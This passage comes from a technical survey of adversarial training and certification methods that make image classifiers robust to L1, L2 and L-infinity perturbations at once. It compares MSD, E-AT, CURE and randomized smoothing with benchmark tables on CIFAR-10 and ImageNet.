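5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then train on the final picture.

All the norms share one gradient computation, so MSD takes about twice as long as ordinary adversarial training, compared with three times for Max.

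On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues used radii of 0.03 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. MSD had a union accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for Avg and 34.9% for Max. Its accuracy under L-infinity attacks alone was 48.0%, so it resisted the other attacks on nearly every image where it resisted those. On MNIST, MSD reached 58.4% and Max 42.1%. The MNIST comparison somewhat overstates MSD's advantage, because Tramèr and Boneh had reported 52.4% for their own Max network at the same radii.

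MSD was also easier to tune than Max. On MNIST, about 40% of the settings tried gave MSD a robust accuracy above 50%, while only 10% gave Max more than 40%.

The large lead over Max on CIFAR-10 did not last. In 2022, Croce and Hein trained an 18-layer residual network with each method and tested each network with the two strongest gradient attacks from AutoAttack. The last row shows their own method, E-AT.

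| Training attacks | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
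| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

Max and MSD are level here, so Max's poor result in 2020 probably came from weak training attacks or bad tuning.

The table also bounds the accuracy lost by resisting L2 and L-infinity together. The Max network's union accuracy for these two attacks is between 44.0% and 45.7%. The lower limit holds because any picture it classifies correctly under all three attacks is also classified correctly under these two. This range is 2 to 4 points below the L-infinity specialist's accuracy under L-infinity attacks. The Max network is less than 3 points below the L2 specialist under L2 attacks, but 8.5 points below it in clean accuracy.

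### Why two norms can do the work of three

Extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT) doesn't use L2 attacks, yet the resulting network resists them almost as well as one trained specifically against L2 attacks. Croce and Hein explain this with a geometric result from their earlier paper, *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019).

Consider an affine classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and picks the label from the sign of the total. An attacker has to move this total by some margin m to change the label. How far the attacker can move it depends on the norm:

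- With an L-infinity budget of a, by a times the sum of the absolute weights.
- With an L1 budget of b, by b times the largest absolute weight, since it is best to spend everything on one value.
- With an L2 budget of r, by r times the L2 length of the list of weights.

The squared L2 length of a list is never more than its largest absolute entry times the sum of its absolute entries. If the classifier resists the first two attackers, the largest absolute weight is below m/b and the sum is below m/a. The L2 length is then below m/√(ab), so the classifier also resists every L2 change up to √(ab). For a = 8/255 and b = 12, this gives a radius of about 0.61, above the usual 0.5. (The 2022 paper prints 0.6178, but its exact formula gives 0.6138.)

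In geometric terms, a flat boundary that avoids both the L1 region and the L-infinity region must also avoid their convex hull, which contains every point on a straight line between the two regions. The largest L2 ball inside the hull has a radius of 0.61. If the boundary is not flat, the classifier is guaranteed to resist only changes that lie in at least one of the two regions, and the largest L2 ball within their union has a radius of 0.22.

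The larger radius is plausible for deep networks but not guaranteed. A ReLU network is piecewise affine, and the argument holds exactly if one piece covers the whole neighbourhood of an image. But the decision boundary can bend where two pieces meet, so it could enter the gap between the two regions without touching either.

Croce and Hein tested this by training networks with pairs of L-infinity and L1 radii that had the same product, from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. The hull gives about the same L2 radius for every pair, whereas the two regions alone give radii from 0.13 to 0.44. The networks' measured L2 robustness was nearly the same for every pair, as predicted from the hull. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh had tested the prediction more directly with attacks that use a fraction of the L-infinity budget and the remaining fraction of the L1 budget, and so can reach every point in the hull.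 These attacks lowered the Max network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 58.0%, so the prediction is close but not exact.

### Converting a robust network in three epochs

E-AT runs only one attack on each batch, either L1 or L-infinity, so an epoch takes about as long as ordinary adversarial training. It chooses the norm at random and favours the one against which the network is currently weaker:

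probability of using L1 = L1 error / (L1 error + L-infinity error)

If the errors are 92% and 52%, for example, it uses L1 attacks on 64% of batches.

The main benefit is that designers can start from a network that somebody else has already made robust in one norm. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein took a very large network trained on L-infinity attacks and continued training it with E-AT for three epochs:

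| Large CIFAR-10 network | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before E-AT | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| After E-AT | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% | 51.2% |

The L2 figure is close to the 81.7% that a network of the same design reaches when trained on L2 attacks from the start, but accuracy under L-infinity attacks falls by 11 points.

On ImageNet, one epoch of training raised the union accuracy of a small vision transformer from 2.7% to 26.7%, at radii of 4/255 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 255 in L1. Its accuracy under L-infinity attacks fell from 41.7% to 36.4%, and its clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.0%.

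Training on several norms also helps somewhat against attacks not defined by any of those norms. Croce and Hein tested CIFAR-10 networks on eight other kinds of attack, including patches and artificial fog. The network trained with E-AT classified 15.9% of pictures correctly under all eight, compared with 8.6% for the best network trained on a single norm.

### Proofs for several norms at once

Croce and Hein's 2019 method was the first to give provable guarantees for every Lp norm with p of at least 1, including L1, L2 and L-infinity. It worked only for small networks and fairly small radii.

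*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) introduced CURE, which extends interval-based certified training to L2 and L-infinity together. For each norm, CURE uses SABR's combination of an attack and a small box. The L2 box is only a hundred-thousandth of the permitted radius, so the L2 part of the training is close to ordinary adversarial training. The simpler versions of CURE combine the two losses as Max and Avg do.

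The stronger versions of CURE add a step called bound alignment. On pictures that already pass the interval test in one norm, this step penalises differences between the worst-case leads that the intervals give for the two norms, so that training for one norm does less damage to robustness in the other. A designer can train a network this way from scratch or fine-tune one already certifiable in L-infinity. The from-scratch version also mixes in updates from ordinary training where they point in a similar direction to those from certified training.

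Jiang and colleagues certified 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with a separate verifier:

| Training | Clean | Certified, L-infinity 8/255 | Certified, L2 0.5 | Certified, L1 1.0 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| L2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| CURE, higher of the two losses | 51.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| CURE, from scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
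| CURE, fine-tuned | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

CURE raised union-certified accuracy from 3.5% to 29.3%, but fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by more than 11 points. The conflict between the norms may be smaller than the low starting figure suggests, because a certified accuracy of 6.0% in L2 doesn't mean that attacks succeed on the other images. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their L2 training uses a box where a ball would be exact, which makes the bounds looser.

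At smaller radii, there is little conflict between the norms to remove. With radii of 2/255 in L-infinity, 0.25 in L2 and 0.5 in L1, training on L-infinity alone gave a union-certified accuracy of 60.3% and CURE gave 61.2%, a difference well within chance. On CIFAR-100 at the same radii, however, CURE doubled union-certified accuracy from 14.8% to 30.4%.

Randomized smoothing needs no special method to cover both norms, because the L2 radii it certifies to prove L-infinity robustness are large enough to cover CURE's L2 radii too. On CIFAR-10, Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, about the same as CURE's certified accuracy against the union of both attacks. At 8/255, Salman and colleagues certified 25%, slightly below CURE's union accuracy.

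Both approaches are far behind adversarial training at the larger radii. The Max network classified at least 44.0% of pictures correctly under L2 and L-infinity attacks of the same sizes. The fine-tuned CURE network classified only 40.2% correctly without any attack, so a better proof could not close its gap.

### Combining two kinds of noise

For L1 and L2, a designer can use two smoothed classifiers. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, take one vote with Gaussian noise, which suits L2, and another with uniform noise, which suits L1. If the noise in each value is uniform between −b and b and the top label gets a share p of the votes, the certified L1 radius is

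r = 2b · (p − ½)

Each vote yields an L2 radius and an L-infinity radius. If the two votes agree on the label, the classifier returns that label with the larger radius for each norm. If only one vote is decisive, the classifier returns that vote's label and radii. If the votes disagree, or neither is decisive, it gives no answer.

Within the larger radius, the certificate rules out a wrong label but not an abstention, which would count as a failure in union accuracy. Suppose the Gaussian vote certifies an L2 radius of 0.8 and the uniform vote only 0.3. After a change of length 0.5, the Gaussian vote still returns the original label, but the uniform vote may not, in which case the combined classifier would abstain.

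Nandi and colleagues reported the average certified radius, counting misclassified pictures as zero, instead of union-certified accuracy. They compared methods at the same clean accuracy. At about 60% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, their full method averaged 0.783 in L1 and 0.742 in L2, while the best earlier method, which uses only Gaussian noise, averaged 0.734 in both. Most of the L1 improvement came from the second vote. With the same trained network, adding uniform noise raised the L1 average from 0.742 to 0.783 and left the L2 average unchanged.

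This approach doesn't extend to L-infinity, where Gaussian noise is already close to the best available. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* likewise recommends Gaussian noise for L-infinity and Laplace noise for L1. A second vote with a different kind of noise therefore adds little when a model must resist both L2 and L-infinity attacks.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

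Networks trained against a single norm are still vulnerable to attacks in other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench and found that their accuracy in the worst norm was on average 23.5 points below their L-infinity score. L1 attacks consistently did the most damage to models trained on L-infinity.

Progress in multi-norm training has slowed. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compared six multi-attack training methods, including E-AT. On CIFAR-10, their average accuracy across the Lp attacks ranged only from 52.9% to 54.0%, compared with 31.1% for the original network. Union accuracy would be lower than these averages. The choice of norms has not changed much either. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) trains its ImageNet networks on L1 and L-infinity together, the same pair as E-AT.

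*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports a larger gain from changing the network itself. Its model contains several expert networks and varies how it uses them from picture to picture. Its union accuracy over L1, L2 and L-infinity was 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for MSD. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, its union accuracy was 39.7%, compared with 35.8% for MSD, and it also had the highest clean accuracy of the methods tested.

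### How much of the trade-off is unavoidable?

The only proven trade-off applies to artificial data, at radii that completely reverse one group of features. For photographs, the only firm limit is that a network's union accuracy (its accuracy when the attacker can use either norm) cannot exceed its accuracy in its weakest norm. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, that norm is generally L-infinity, so the L-infinity accuracy of a network trained only against L-infinity attacks is a reasonable ceiling on union accuracy for the same network design and training set.

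Better training has closed most of the gap to that ceiling for small networks. The 18-layer network trained only on L-infinity attacks had a union accuracy of 6.3% over the three norms, and Max raised this to 44.0%, about 4 points below the ceiling of 48.1%. For the large network, E-AT raised union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%, still 14 points below the ceiling of 65.6%. The very short fine-tuning may explain part of that gap, since Croce and Hein found that more epochs steadily improved union accuracy.

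Tramèr and Boneh's Max and Avg networks reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training pictures but did much worse on new ones. The networks had enough capacity to fit the combined attacks but failed to learn features that also work on new pictures. More training data might therefore narrow the gap, though it would not remove a conflict like the one in the theorem.

A network that had to resist only L2 and L-infinity attacks would probably lose less accuracy than these networks did, because they also had to resist L1 attacks. Training on L-infinity attacks alone gave the 18-layer network 59.7% accuracy under L2 attacks, only 9 points below the L2 specialist, but almost no robustness to L1 attacks.
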